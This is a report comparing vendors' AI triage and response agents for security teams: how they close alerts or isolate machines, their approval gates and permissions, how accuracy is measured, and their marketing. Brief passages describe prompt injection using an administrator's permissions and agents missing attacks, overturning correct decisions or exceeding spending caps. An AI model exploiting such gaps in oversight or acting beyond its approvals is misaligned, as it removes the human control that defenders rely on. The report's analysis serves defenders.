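CrowdStrike introduced Charlotte AI Detection Triage in February 2025 as part of Charlotte AI, its collection of AI agents. The agent examines new alerts from CrowdStrike's own detectors. *Unleash mission-ready agents*, the company's November 2026 list of agents, describes it as classifying new detections and recommending next steps.

For the accountant's laptop, the agent would give a verdict (real attack or false alarm), a confidence score, a recommendation and an explanation. CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC*, a product page updated for the company's 2026 conference, says security teams use their own criteria and playbooks to decide whether to escalate, close or route a detection. By default, the prebuilt agents only provide information, summaries and recommendations.

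Closing an alert is therefore "recommends only" until the customer builds something that acts on the verdict. A customer could, for example, create a workflow that closes an alert when the verdict is "false positive" and the confidence score is above 95%. From then on, closing runs once set up, as it does with Microsoft's agent. (The same workflow tools can also contain a device.)

When a Microsoft customer switches on triage, automatic closing is switched on too. A CrowdStrike customer can switch on triage, compare its verdicts with the analysts' decisions for a month, and then decide which alerts to close automatically. This is more cautious, but a team that never builds the workflow to close alerts still has to go through the whole queue.

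### Google, Splunk and SentinelOne

Google's Triage and Investigation agent is part of Google Security Operations, the company's platform for SOC teams. During the public preview, customers had to opt in through a menu, according to Google Cloud's *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps alert triage and investigation*. The agent is now generally available. According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, automatic investigations are on by default for customers who have opted in and have the necessary administrator permissions, so the agent investigates supported alerts without waiting for a request.

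The agent searches the customer's logs, looks up suspicious files and addresses in Google's threat intelligence, explains commands in plain language and reconstructs which program started which. An investigation takes 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most. The number of automatic investigations is limited, and alerts over the limit aren't queued, so the agent doesn't analyze them automatically. If 400 laptops raise an alert at once, the agent may not investigate all of them.

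Google's SOC agent produces a verdict and a confidence score, which a playbook can use in later steps, according to Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation*. In one scenario in Google Cloud's *Triage and respond to cases*, a playbook acts on a high-confidence verdict that a suspicious script is a real attack. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* reports that the agent also supports closing alerts. Most likely, the agent only gives a verdict, and an analyst or a playbook closes the alert.

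Splunk, which makes a widely used SIEM product, has a triage agent that customers can turn on or off, either entirely or for certain detections. The agent gives analysts a verdict, the reasons for it and recommended next steps before anyone opens the alert.

Purple AI is SentinelOne's AI product for analysts. SentinelOne keeps much of its documentation behind a customer login, so a buyer should ask the company whether Purple AI can close alerts and whether it does so by default.

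| Agent | How it starts | Closing a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Security Alert Triage Agent, May 2026 | An administrator sets it up | Runs once set up |
| CrowdStrike Charlotte AI Detection Triage, 2026 | Automatically on CrowdStrike's own detections, for customers with Charlotte AI | Recommends only, until the customer builds a workflow |
| Google Triage and Investigation agent, 2026 | The customer opts in | Probably recommends only, until the customer builds a playbook |
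| Splunk Triage agent, undated | The customer can turn it on or off | Apparently recommends only |

### What CrowdStrike means by 98% accuracy

CrowdStrike advertises a "decision accuracy" of over 98% for its triage agent. A footnote on the product page defines this as the share of the agent's decisions that match those of Falcon Complete, the CrowdStrike managed service whose analysts handle alerts for customers. CrowdStrike (2025) more accurately called the same figure an "agreement rate" in the launch announcement.

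Agreement with experienced analysts is some evidence that the agent's decisions are correct, but the analysts can also be wrong. If an attack is disguised well enough that both the agent and the analysts dismiss it, CrowdStrike counts the decision as correct. CrowdStrike also developed the agent with the Falcon Complete team and trained it on millions of triage decisions, so the agent has in effect learned to imitate the people who grade it and may repeat their mistakes.

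CrowdStrike's claim about time savings gives a rough idea of the scale. CrowdStrike says the agent saves customers more than 40 hours a week on average, which it calculates by multiplying the number of alerts by five minutes:

40 hours × 60 minutes / 5 minutes per alert = 480 alerts a week

With 98% agreement, the agent would disagree with the analysts on about ten of those 480 alerts. It matters a great deal whether those are false alarms that the agent treated as real or attacks that it dismissed, but neither the announcement nor the product page gives that breakdown.

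### How closing every alert scores 99%

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are real. Perfect analysts would escalate those 100 and close the other 9,900. A program that closes every alert without reading it agrees with the analysts on 9,900 of them:

9,900 / 10,000 = 99%

The program scores higher than 98% and misses every attack.

An agent with exactly 98% agreement disagrees with the perfect analysts on 200 alerts. These could be almost any mixture of missed attacks and unnecessary escalations, as two hypothetical agents illustrate:

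| | Closes everything | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed, out of 100 | 100 | 80 | 5 |
| False alarms sent to analysts | 0 | 120 | 195 |
| Agreement with perfect analysts | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Closed alerts that were harmless | 99% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Alerts sent to analysts | 0% | 1.4% | 2.9% |

Agent B is far better than agent A, but they have the same agreement rate. The most useful number is the false-negative rate, the share of real attacks that the agent dismisses:

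false-negative rate = attacks missed / all real attacks

The false-negative rate, the share of real attacks that the agent closes as harmless, is 80% for agent A and 5% for agent B. A buyer also needs to know what share of all alerts the agent sends to analysts, because an agent that escalates everything has a false-negative rate of zero but saves analysts no work. When attacks are rare, the share of closed alerts that were harmless is close to 100% even for a program that closes everything, so a high figure should not reassure a buyer.

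An agreement rate of 98% is less informative when real attacks are rarer. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on a multi-agent triage system, cites research in which false alarms approached 99% of alerts, and industry reports that put them at only 40–45%. If 45% of the 10,000 alerts were false, 5,500 would be real, and an agent with 98% agreement could miss at most 200 of them, or 3.6%, which would be a good result. CrowdStrike's figure would therefore be much more useful if the company published the share of real attacks in the sample, and more useful still if it added the false-negative rate.

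### Microsoft's trial with 167 analysts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a Microsoft paper, tested the phishing agent with 167 security analysts from outside the company. The analysts reviewed emails from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which were malicious. One group worked without the agent. A second saw its verdicts and explanations. A third received the emails in the agent's order, with suspected phishing first, but didn't know an agent was involved.

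The agent classified all 93 emails correctly. Only 11 of them were malicious, so this isn't strong evidence of its accuracy. An agent that catches 80% of phishing emails would catch all 11 about 9% of the time. Microsoft's internal tests on large random samples found precision and recall (the share of malicious emails that the agent catches) both close to 80%. Bono therefore planted mistakes to imitate that accuracy. Each analyst's queue of 25 emails included one harmless email presented as if the agent had judged it malicious, and one malicious email presented as if the agent had judged it harmless.

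Bono then calculated what would happen if analysts looked only at the emails the agent considered malicious, which is how the product works:

| | Without the agent | With the agent, no mistakes | With the agent, planted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| Recall | 79% | 88% | 70% |

Analysts also found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of that gain came from not having to look at the emails the agent closed.

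Bono's conclusion that the agent saves time without reducing protection is too strong for the case with planted mistakes. After adjusting for analysts' experience, Bono estimates that recall fell by four percentage points. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the trial was too small to show that recall stayed the same. The drop is also slightly larger than the three points Bono gives as an example of an acceptable change.

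If a company's employees report 1,000 emails and 118 are malicious, as in Microsoft's sample, an agent with 80% recall would close about 24 phishing emails as harmless. Its overall accuracy would still be about 95%. The analysts who worked without the agent were about as good at finding phishing, catching 79% of malicious emails.

### Whether a second look helps

The planted mistakes also tested whether analysts would catch what the agent missed. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts overlooked 46% of the malicious emails that carried a planted "harmless" verdict, compared with 17% of the same kind of email for analysts working without the agent.

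Bono takes this as support for automatic closing, because analysts mostly agree anyway when the agent judges an email harmless. But it equally supports having analysts check closed emails without seeing the agent's verdict. Analysts who didn't know the verdict would catch about 20 of the 24 phishing emails in the example.

That check would take roughly 35 hours, because the agent would close about 882 of the 1,000 emails and an analyst without the agent took about 2.4 minutes per harmless email. (The paper gives the unit as seconds, but the totals for 25 emails only make sense in minutes.) A bank might well think finding 20 phishing emails is worth 35 hours, but a small firm with one security employee would have to close the emails automatically or leave many unread.

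Bono tested the agent before its general release and expected it to improve, so the current version may catch more than 80%. The results cover only phishing, not the identity and cloud alerts that Microsoft added later.

According to TechInformed, Google reported in June 2026 that its agent had investigated more than 5 million alerts and cut a typical 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds. These figures measure volume and speed, but not the agent's false-negative rate. Google's security subsidiary Mandiant evaluates the agent, and those evaluations could provide that rate if Google chose to publish it.

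### Tests by researchers

Researchers outside the vendors' product teams have mostly tested general-purpose language models. Their results don't measure these products directly, but they show where triage agents can fail.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on alerts from two public datasets. In the first, 50 of the 100 alerts were real attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5 caught 48 of them and recognized every false alarm, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught all 50 but mistook four false alarms for attacks. In the second, only five of the 35 alerts were real attacks, and each model missed one of them. GPT-5's accuracy there was 97.1%, but its false-negative rate was 20%. Five attacks are far too few for a reliable rate, but the result shows that a model can have high accuracy and still detect attacks poorly.

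Tsegai and colleagues ran a larger and more realistic test. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a company network, including an attack, through a working SIEM. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 were part of the attack. An agent received one alert at a time and had to decide what to search for before closing or escalating it. The researchers compared five common ways of organizing an agent, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

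The simplest design, which made a few searches and then decided, did best, but it missed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). Its overall accuracy works out to about 93%. The worst design missed 70.2% of the attack alerts.

The agents' search records suggest that they missed some attacks because they often treated an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned anything, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. On the accountant's laptop, an agent might search for the script under the wrong filename, find nothing and close the alert.

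Agents made more mistakes when asked to check their own work. On review, one design corrected 25 wrong decisions but changed 132 correct ones to wrong ones. Most designs also gathered less evidence before closing an alert than before escalating it, even though nobody reviews closed alerts.

Tsegai and colleagues then built an agent system that avoids these problems. One agent investigates and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. Closing an alert requires either positive evidence that the activity is harmless or a sufficiently complete search. The system missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, while the five earlier designs sent 8.5–14.0%.

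This is a large improvement for a modest amount of extra work, but the result is probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers tested the system on the same alerts they had used to decide what to fix. Nearly all the attack alerts also came from an attacker scanning a web server, which sets off many alerts at once, so an agent could miss some of them and still catch the attack. Newer models might make fewer of these mistakes. Still, a small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, did almost as well in the new system as GPT-4.1, which suggests that how a vendor organizes its agent matters a lot.

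A customer usually can't see how a vendor has organized its agent, but can test which alerts the agent closes. Simulating attacks is more efficient than rereading a random sample of closed alerts, which works poorly when attacks are rare. Agent A, which misses 80 of 100 attacks, closes 9,860 alerts, and a random sample of 100 of them would contain none of the missed attacks about 44% of the time. If the security team instead staged 20 harmless imitations of real attacks, each setting off one alert, agent A would close about 16 of those alerts and agent B about one.

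## AI agents and workflows that can carry out a response

When a triage agent classifies an alert as a real attack, an analyst usually has to respond. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks also sell agents and workflows that can carry out the response, such as isolating a laptop. By default, neither company's agents isolate a laptop without a person's approval. Customers can remove that requirement, and the workflows they build themselves may not include it.

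### From a verdict to an action

A language model only produces text, so it can't disconnect a laptop by itself. The vendor gives it tools, which are functions that other software runs on request. Each tool has a description of what it does and what information it needs. To isolate the laptop, the model writes a request naming the isolation tool and the laptop. The surrounding software checks whether the agent may use that tool, then either runs it or holds the request until a person approves. A phishing email might cause the model to request an isolation, but the model can't approve its own request as long as that software does the checking.

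Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex AgentiX* (2026), an interview with the product manager Ariel Blaier, describes how the company's agents choose their tools. Software first narrows the tools to a small set that fits the request and the case. The agent then takes a step, looks at the result and decides what to do next. If a tool returns an error, the agent can try again with corrected inputs, switch to another tool, or stop and ask for missing information.

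For the accountant's laptop, an agent might plan to look up the script, search for other computers that ran it, check the employee's recent logins and then isolate the laptop. Only the isolation changes anything, so approval matters most there. If the search shows that the IT department ran the script on 400 laptops, the agent can drop the isolation from its plan, but it could also isolate all 400.

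### What CrowdStrike's agents do by default

CrowdStrike says that, as of 2026, Charlotte AI takes no automated response actions by default. It therefore only recommends actions such as isolating a laptop or closing an alert.

CrowdStrike says that any action affecting the customer's environment needs explicit configuration and approval by an authorized member of the security team. The approval probably applies to the configuration, because CrowdStrike also says that customers can set actions to run autonomously, but the requirement could also mean that a person has to approve every isolation.

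Two products let customers set up AI agents or workflows that can carry out a response. One is Charlotte AI AgentWorks, where customers build their own agents. According to CrowdStrike's *Charlotte AI AgentWorks*, the customer describes the agent's task in ordinary language, chooses a language model, and specifies what data the agent can access, which actions it can take and when. The customer also decides which actions need an analyst's approval. If the customer gives an agent the isolation tool and doesn't require approval, the agent runs isolation on its own once it is set up.

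CrowdStrike's *AgentWorks*, a guide for programmers, describes a connector through which outside AI assistants can start these agents. When an agent requests a tool that needs approval, its run stops with the status "waiting_for_tool_approval". The assistant can check that status but can't approve the tool. CrowdStrike's connector is stricter than Darktrace's, which lets an assistant confirm responses in one of Darktrace's products.

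The other product is Charlotte Agentic SOAR, which runs workflows that combine fixed steps with agents. It builds on Falcon Fusion SOAR, CrowdStrike's existing workflow software. In April 2025, CrowdStrike (2025) gave the example of a workflow that uses a triage result and company policies to determine whether to contain the device, then writes separate messages about the incident for executives and the SOC.

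In such a workflow, the customer could add an approval step just before containment. CrowdStrike lets customers choose which steps have these checkpoints, so they can also choose to have none. *How Charlotte AI AgentWorks Fuels Security's Agentic Ecosystem* (CrowdStrike, 2026) says that agents from other companies can also take part in these workflows, so CrowdStrike's software could isolate a laptop because of another vendor's verdict.

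### A test of an agent inside a workflow

*Initial Experiences with CrowdStrike Agents in AgentWorks*, by Yovanovich, describes a few weeks of work with an agent that triages alerts inside a workflow. The agent returned a verdict, and the workflow added it to a ticket and either closed or escalated the alert. Yovanovich recommends never letting the agent itself close or change anything. Leaving those actions to the workflow lets analysts see exactly why it closed an alert, and lets a customer turn on automation for one environment at a time. Yovanovich also advises that the workflow escalate the alert if it can't read the agent's answer.

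This arrangement still depends on the agent's advice. In one test, the flagged file was cmd.exe, a normal Windows program that an attacker had used to download and run something malicious. In its longer runs, the agent recognized the program as legitimate and warned against blocking it. In a cheaper run on the same alert, it recommended blocking the file, which would have broken cmd.exe on every machine. It also treated eight machines running the normal program as evidence of an attack campaign.

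An analyst asked to approve blocking cmd.exe would almost certainly have refused, since it is one of the best-known programs in Windows, but a workflow that blocked files whenever the agent recommended it would have blocked it.

Yovanovich also found that after a change to the format of an agent's input or output, existing workflows kept running the agent's old version, with its old instructions and tools. CrowdStrike's interface didn't show that the old version was running. Undoing the format change didn't fix the problem, and only a newly created workflow used the current version. Yovanovich reproduced the problem with a new agent.

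If an administrator changes an agent's output format and later removes its isolation tool, an existing workflow might still run the version that can isolate laptops. Yovanovich didn't test this case, and CrowdStrike may have fixed the problem, but an administrator who removes a dangerous tool should build a new workflow and check the record of its first run.

CrowdStrike charges for agents in credits, and customers can cap the credits an agent uses in one run. In one test, an agent capped at half a credit used a full credit. It had called several tools at once before the accounting stopped it, although Yovanovich thinks CrowdStrike may simply have rounded up. An overrun like this hardly matters when the tools only search logs, but if they isolate machines, several could be offline before the cap takes effect. A spending cap is therefore a poor substitute for a limit on isolations like the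 one in Cortex XDR.

### Palo Alto Networks' sensitive actions

Palo Alto Networks sells its agents as Cortex AgentiX, both separately and within other products, including Cortex XSIAM, its platform for security operations center (SOC) teams. Some of the ready-made agents can take action as well as advise. The company's *Manage Cortex AgentiX agents* lists an endpoint investigation agent that handles containment, evidence collection and remediation on individual computers.

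According to Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Assistant security*, an agent can use only the actions assigned to it, and only within the permissions of the user who gives it the task. Actions marked as sensitive need the user's explicit approval and "never run automatically". For example, if an analyst asks the agent to deal with a threat on an accountant's laptop, the agent can investigate and plan the isolation, but it must ask the analyst to confirm before isolating the laptop. The agent can't isolate it if the analyst doesn't have permission to.

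How much this protects a new customer depends on which actions are marked as sensitive from the start. Palo Alto Networks' undated *Manage actions* says the product includes more than 50 ready-made actions and marks those that "affect system reality". It lists isolating an endpoint and revoking a user's access as examples of operations that need this protection. By default, an agent therefore needs approval to isolate an endpoint.

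*Manage actions* is better evidence of which Cortex AgentiX actions are marked as sensitive by default, because it deals specifically with the ready-made actions. Palo Alto Networks' *Get Started with Cortex AgentiX* (2025), in its April 2026 version, says that customers "can mark" actions that make real changes as sensitive, which could be misread to mean that none are marked at first.

Customers can remove the mark from a ready-made action or add it to one. The permission that controls this appears to be Manage Actions, which Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex Agentic Assistant Agents* suggests giving to security engineers but not to ordinary analysts. Because the mark belongs to the action, removing it would presumably affect every agent that uses the action. One engineer could end the approval requirement for isolation across the whole company, and isolation, once set up, would then run without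 approval. The phrase "never run automatically" therefore applies to an action only while it has the mark.

Customers can also turn their own scripts and commands into actions, and they decide which of these to mark as needing approval. For example, if an engineer adds a script that isolates laptops through another vendor's product and doesn't mark it, an agent can run it without asking, even though the built-in isolation action still needs approval.

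### Agents and playbooks that start by themselves

Palo Alto Networks' Agentic Response feature lets a rule start an agent as soon as a matching alert appears. An analyst chatting with an agent can approve its actions, but there may be no analyst present when a rule starts one at night. The feature is in preview and off by default, and customers have to ask the company for access.

According to Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Response (Preview)*, the agent works autonomously except when it reaches a sensitive action, where it pauses and creates a task for a person to approve or decline. If the action is disconnecting a laptop from the network, the laptop stays connected until someone approves.

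The approval request also appears in a conversation shared by everyone working on the alert. To answer it there, a user needs permission to interact with agents, which Palo Alto Networks recommends giving to all roles. A customer should ask whether approving an isolation also requires permission to isolate computers. If it doesn't, a junior analyst could approve an action they aren't allowed to take themselves.

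Palo Alto Networks warns that testing a rule's instructions to an agent can have real effects in other companies' products. For example, if the agent creates a support ticket during the test, the ticket is real. The company recommends editing the sample data before the test.

A rule can start a customer's playbook without an agent, and marking a command as sensitive doesn't appear to stop a playbook from running it. Palo Alto Networks' *Create an automation rule* gives the example of a custom playbook that runs when malware reaches a computer's disk. Depending on what the antivirus did, the playbook either quarantines the machine or closes the investigation. The example includes no approval step. Unless customers add manual tasks to a playbook, isolation runs without approval once it is set up.

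An agent can also start a playbook. One of Palo Alto Networks' suggested uses for Agentic Response is an agent that finds the cause of a cloud problem and chooses which "pre-approved" playbook to run. The customer has approved the playbook in advance, but not the agent's decision to run it. If the playbook isolates machines, the customer should check whether the action that starts it is marked as sensitive.

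### Playbooks that the vendor manages

Palo Alto Networks turned on a set of its own playbooks for every Cortex XSIAM customer environment created on or after May 31, 2026. Customers with older environments have to request them. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Autonomous playbooks*, the playbooks cover alerts from the company's analytics for Windows, Mac and Linux computers, among other systems.

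Palo Alto Networks' *Unveiling Autonomous Playbooks* (2026), a blog post from May, says that the playbooks wait for an analyst's approval before taking sensitive or impactful actions. By default, then, they investigate on their own but don't isolate a laptop without approval. The company's documentation, *Manage autonomous playbooks*, partly supports this, since it describes a flag on tasks that need manual approval and a list of each playbook's potential responses.

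Customers can disable these playbooks but can't edit them. Palo Alto Networks updates them automatically and enables new ones by default. This saves work, but the vendor could change which steps need approval without the customer doing anything, so customers would have to recheck the list of potential responses after updates.

The order of the rules also matters, because only the first matching rule runs. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Manage autonomous automation rules*, the vendor's rules start at the end of the list, so a customer's own rule for the same alert takes priority. Palo Alto Networks' *Enable autonomous playbooks* says that turning the whole feature off and on again reactivates rules the customer had disabled and, if the customer had moved the vendor's rules, returns them to the top of the list. They would then override the customer's own rules.

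The autonomous playbooks can run 100 times an hour, and runs beyond that may be delayed. If the IT department's script raised a separate alert on each of 400 laptops, the last investigation might start about four hours after the first. An analyst would probably have recognized the script by then, but alerts from a real attack on 400 laptops would wait in the same queue.

| What starts the isolation in Cortex | Starting state | Isolating the laptop |
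|---|---|---|
| An analyst asks a ready-made agent | Agent supplied by the vendor | Waits for approval |
| A rule starts an agent | Off, in preview | Waits for approval |
| A vendor-managed playbook | On for environments created since May 31, 2026 | Waits for approval |
| A rule starts the customer's own playbook | The customer builds it | Runs once set up, unless the customer adds an approval step |
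| An agent uses a custom script without the sensitive mark | The customer registers it | Runs once set up |

Customers can also exempt critical users, IP addresses and domains from automated remediation, whether a playbook or an agent carries it out. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Automation Exclusion Center*, all the exclusion policies are on by default, but their lists are empty, so they protect nothing until the customer adds entries. Every user of the product can also edit the lists by default. Palo Alto Networks recommends restricting who can edit them, and a customer should do so before relying on a list to protect the emergency administrator account.

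### Approval in Splunk SOAR

In the cloud version of Splunk SOAR, Splunk's workflow product, an action needs approval only if the customer has assigned approvers to the "asset", the connected device or application that carries out the action, such as a firewall. To isolate the accountant's laptop, Splunk SOAR would use the EDR product as the asset. If that product has no assigned approvers, the isolation runs immediately, according to Splunk's undated documentation.

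An action that only reads information never needs approval. If a new connection has no approvers, its users and playbooks can also make changes immediately. This includes isolation, which runs without approval once set up unless the customer adds approvers.

When there are approvers, a single refusal stops the action. If too few of the primary approvers respond before a deadline, the request goes to a second group, and then to executives if that group also misses its deadline. If the executives don't respond in time either, the request expires and the action doesn't run. With a one-hour deadline at each level, an unanswered request made at 2 a.m. to disconnect a laptop would expire at 5 a.m., and the laptop would stay connected.

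Approvers can also delegate their vote to several people, but all of them must then approve. A manager who delegates to four colleagues before a holiday, so that at least one is available, would make the isolation less likely to happen in time.

A playbook can optionally add its own reviewer for an individual action. These rules apply to Splunk SOAR and may not apply to the AI agents from Splunk or its parent company, Cisco. Buyers of those agents, or of Hyperautomation, SentinelOne's workflow builder, should ask whether a newly added isolation step waits for a person's approval or runs immediately.

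### An agent that changes who can log in

Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent helps prevent attacks by suggesting policies for Conditional Access, the part of Entra ID that decides when somebody may log in. A policy might require a code from the user's phone, or admit only devices that meet the company's security requirements. A policy the agent suggests could keep a compromised laptop out of the company's email until somebody fixes it, but the agent can't isolate the laptop.

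An administrator has to start the agent, which then checks every 24 hours for overlapping policies and for new users and applications that no suitable policy protects. It also looks for policies with too many exceptions, which leave gaps, and policies with none, which could lock everybody out. It can review up to 300 users and 150 applications in a run.

According to Microsoft, the agent changes an existing policy only after an administrator approves the suggestion. The default for new policies became stricter between February and June 2026. In February, Microsoft said that the agent could create them without approval in report-only mode, in which Entra ID records what a policy would have done but doesn't enforce it. By June, Microsoft said that the agent couldn't create new policies, even in report-only mode, unless the customer changed the setting.

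Microsoft also seems to have reduced the agent's role in introducing a policy. In December 2025, it described an automatic option in which the agent enabled an approved policy for one group of employees and then extended it to others on a schedule. By June 2026, according to Microsoft, the administrator carried out the rollout plan while the agent advised when to continue or go back.

So this agent could now do less without approval, while Defender's attack disruption could do more. Microsoft may have judged that a mistaken login policy is harder to contain than a mistaken isolation, because the policy can affect every employee at once. Administrators who set up the agent before June should check the setting, because the new default may not have replaced their earlier choice.

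The agent can file each suggestion as a change request through an integration with ServiceNow, which many IT departments use to manage their work. When somebody approves the request there, the agent can make the change automatically. This feature was in preview when Microsoft described it. Customers who use it should check who can approve these requests in ServiceNow and whether ServiceNow approves any of them automatically, because a new login policy may then take effect without anyone having looked at it.

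### Whose permissions the agent uses

Palo Alto Networks' agents use the permissions of the user who gives them a task. The company's *Beyond Playbooks* gives the example that an agent can't isolate a host if the user can't. CrowdStrike says that Charlotte AI also respects the user's existing permissions. This largely prevents the "confused deputy" problem, because a junior analyst gains no extra power by asking an agent.

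An agent that acts with its user's permissions is riskier when those permissions are broad. If a prompt injection succeeds while the agent is working for an administrator, the agent can use the administrator's permissions, within the limits of its assigned tools and any required approvals. Giving the agent a separate identity that can only read email would limit the damage more reliably.

When a rule starts a playbook in Cortex, the system runs it, so the limits on an individual user's access no longer apply. Only the permissions of the connected products limit what the playbook can do. If an analyst may manage only the laptops in one office, an automated playbook on that analyst's case could still isolate a server in another office. A mistake may also go unnoticed for longest when no person is directing the work.

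Microsoft's Conditional Access agent originally used the identity of the administrator who turned it on. Some companies give administrators their privileges only for a limited time, and the agent failed when those privileges expired. Microsoft says agents turned on after November 17, 2025 no longer use the administrator's identity. Customers with an older installation can switch the agent to a separate identity, but they can't switch back.

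A separate identity also makes the audit log clearer. Under the old arrangement, the log linked the agent's actions to the administrator who had enabled it, even if that person wasn't working at the time. But a log with only the agent's name wouldn't show who had asked for the action. Palo Alto Networks records both the agent and the user who started it.

An agent with its own identity can still have broad permissions. Microsoft's Application Lifecycle Management Agent, which is in preview, has an identity that can create and disable applications. The separate identity would do little to protect the people who use those applications if someone manipulated the agent, so the customer still has to read the list of permissions.

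Microsoft's Access Review Agent combines the two approaches. It helps managers decide whether employees still need access to particular systems. According to Microsoft, the agent gathers information and saves recommendations under its own identity, but the final decision is made under the identity of the person who makes it. A response agent could work the same way, reading logs under its own identity and isolating the laptop under the identity of the analyst who approves the action.

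That would leave the laptop connected at 2 a.m. if no analyst were on duty. A company that wants it isolated anyway has to grant standing permission to some identity, and would be wise to have that permission cover ordinary laptops but not the servers that handle everyone's logins.

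## What vendors advertise and what customers switch on

The advertising mostly describes what a product can do once a customer has configured it, and surveys suggest that most customers haven't allowed their products to do that much. Going by the advertising alone, a buyer would expect almost any of these products to isolate the accountant's laptop at 2 a.m. on its own. By default, Microsoft Defender probably would, while the agents from CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks would wait for a person or only give advice.

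### Advertising beside documentation

CrowdStrike opens its product page for Charlotte AI by claiming that the product "reasons, decides, and acts at machine speed", but states in the FAQ on the same page that it takes no automated response actions by default. The two statements are compatible because the opening claim describes Charlotte AI after a customer has set it up. In a September 2026 announcement, CrowdStrike explained that customers set the autonomy of each workflow, from human approval to fully autonomous execution.

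Headings on a vendor's page are a poor guide to a product's settings. CrowdStrike puts the same sentence about responding at machine speed under "Take action across your stack" on one version of the page and under "Act autonomously, with control" on another.

The claims about closing alerts are harder to reconcile. In February 2025 CrowdStrike announced that its triage agent worked autonomously, "filtering out false positives and closing low-risk alerts". According to the 2026 FAQ, security teams decide which alerts to close. The 2025 announcement also mentioned limits that customers define, so CrowdStrike may have been describing a customer with a finished workflow. But the announcement didn't say so, and a reader could reasonably have expected the agent to close alerts as soon as it started triage.

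Palo Alto Networks advertises more autonomy than its agents have by default. The company's *AI is making adversaries 100x faster* calls autonomous security the only answer and promises agents that "independently resolve incidents". It also promises customers full control, with human approval "when needed". The company's documentation lists isolation as a sensitive action that requires human approval. The advertisement and the documentation are compatible if most of the incidents that agents resolve alone are false alarms, which need no isolation, but the advertisement doesn't specify which incidents it means.

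The word "autonomous" causes much of the confusion. The Palo Alto Networks blog post *2025* (Cross, 2025) announces that the autonomous SOC has become a reality, and two sentences later mentions human oversight for sensitive actions. The conference talk *Trust, Then Autonomy* (bfilar, 2026) objects that vendors use the word for products that need a person for every action. It argues that autonomy is something a customer grants a product over time, based on evidence. That is good advice, but Microsoft allowed Defender's attack disruption to act before the customer had seen any evidence.

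By contrast, Microsoft's advertising stresses that security teams stay in control of attack disruption, although Defender may contain a device before anybody on the team has opened the incident. "Control" here means that the team can exclude assets beforehand and reverse actions afterwards. Those options are useful, but a buyer who expects to approve actions first will be surprised. The advertising doesn't contradict Microsoft's documentation, which openly describes the feature as on by default.

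Darktrace's advertising is too vague to compare. On a web page for its report *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the company offers to isolate and stop attacks faster, "without disrupting the business". How fast its product stops an attack depends on the mode, and Darktrace doesn't publish which mode is the default. It also gives no count of mistaken blocks alongside the slogan.

| Vendor | Advertised | Documented | Comparison |
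|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Charlotte AI acts at machine speed | No automated response by default | Different settings |
| CrowdStrike, February 2025 | The triage agent closes low-risk alerts | The customer decides what to close | Apparent conflict, unless the customer has built a workflow |
| Palo Alto Networks | Agents resolve incidents independently | Isolation by an agent waits for approval | Compatible, but the advertisement is vague |
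| Microsoft | Security teams stay in control | Containment runs by default | Compatible, if control means reversal and exclusions |
| Darktrace | Faster isolation without disruption | Three modes, no public default | Too vague to compare |

### Where the response-time figures come from

Vendors often measure speed by MTTR, usually short for mean time to respond. CrowdStrike's product page advertises an MTTR three times faster, 70% less manual effort during investigations and 90% less incident response time. The footnotes attribute each figure to a customer-reported assessment and refer to a case study, but don't give the customer's response settings.

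The first figure apparently comes from CrowdStrike's *Blackbaud Achieves 3x Faster Threat Response with Charlotte AI*. Blackbaud, a software company, ran more than 30,000 AI-driven investigations in 30 days. It had also moved its security operations onto CrowdStrike's platform after struggling with fragmented older tools. The case study credits Charlotte AI with the faster response, but replacing the old tools probably helped too, and it's impossible to separate the two effects using one customer's experience.

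The same page advertises responses that are three times as fast and a 90% cut in response time. Responding three times as fast cuts the time by 67%, while a 90% cut means responding ten times as fast. A buyer can't tell which improvement to expect, or whether to expect either.

A 2025 CrowdStrike data sheet also advertises "75% faster answers", based on a survey of early adopters. The figure refers to how quickly analysts get answers from a chat interface, not how quickly the product acts on a laptop.

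Palo Alto Networks' main figure comes from the press release that launched its Cortex AgentiX agents, in which the company wrote that the product "delivers up to a 98% reduction in MTTR with 75% less manual work" (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). The company's blog post from the same day, *The Agentic AI Platform for the Agentic Workforce of the Future* (2025), repeats both numbers. Neither document has a footnote or describes a method, and it is hard to see how customers could have achieved these results with a product that launched that day.

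The 98% and 75% figures seem to predate Palo Alto Networks' agents. A copy of the company's *Innovate with Us*, a sign-up page for people interested in AgentiX, credits the same figures to the security automation that the company pioneered a decade earlier, and says that much more is possible with agents. The copy is hosted on another organization's website, so it is weak evidence by itself, but older marketing supports it. *Cortex XSOAR* (2023), a data sheet for Palo Alto Networks' playbook software, advertises a cut in response times from three days to 25 minutes, or more than 99%. Those customers got their results with fixed playbooks, two years before AgentiX.

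If so, the 98% is evidence that automation can greatly shorten a response, but not that AI agents do. The figure also comes from products that let customers choose which steps need approval, and Palo Alto Networks doesn't report what they chose.

The meaning of MTTR also varies. In Palo Alto Networks' *Fight AI with AI*, the 98% is a cut in *median* time to resolution, and one organization went from several days to 13 seconds. The same result appears in *CBTS resolves incidents in seconds with platformization featuring Cortex XSIAM*, a summary of a case study about CBTS, which runs security for other organizations and fully automates about 105 incidents a day.

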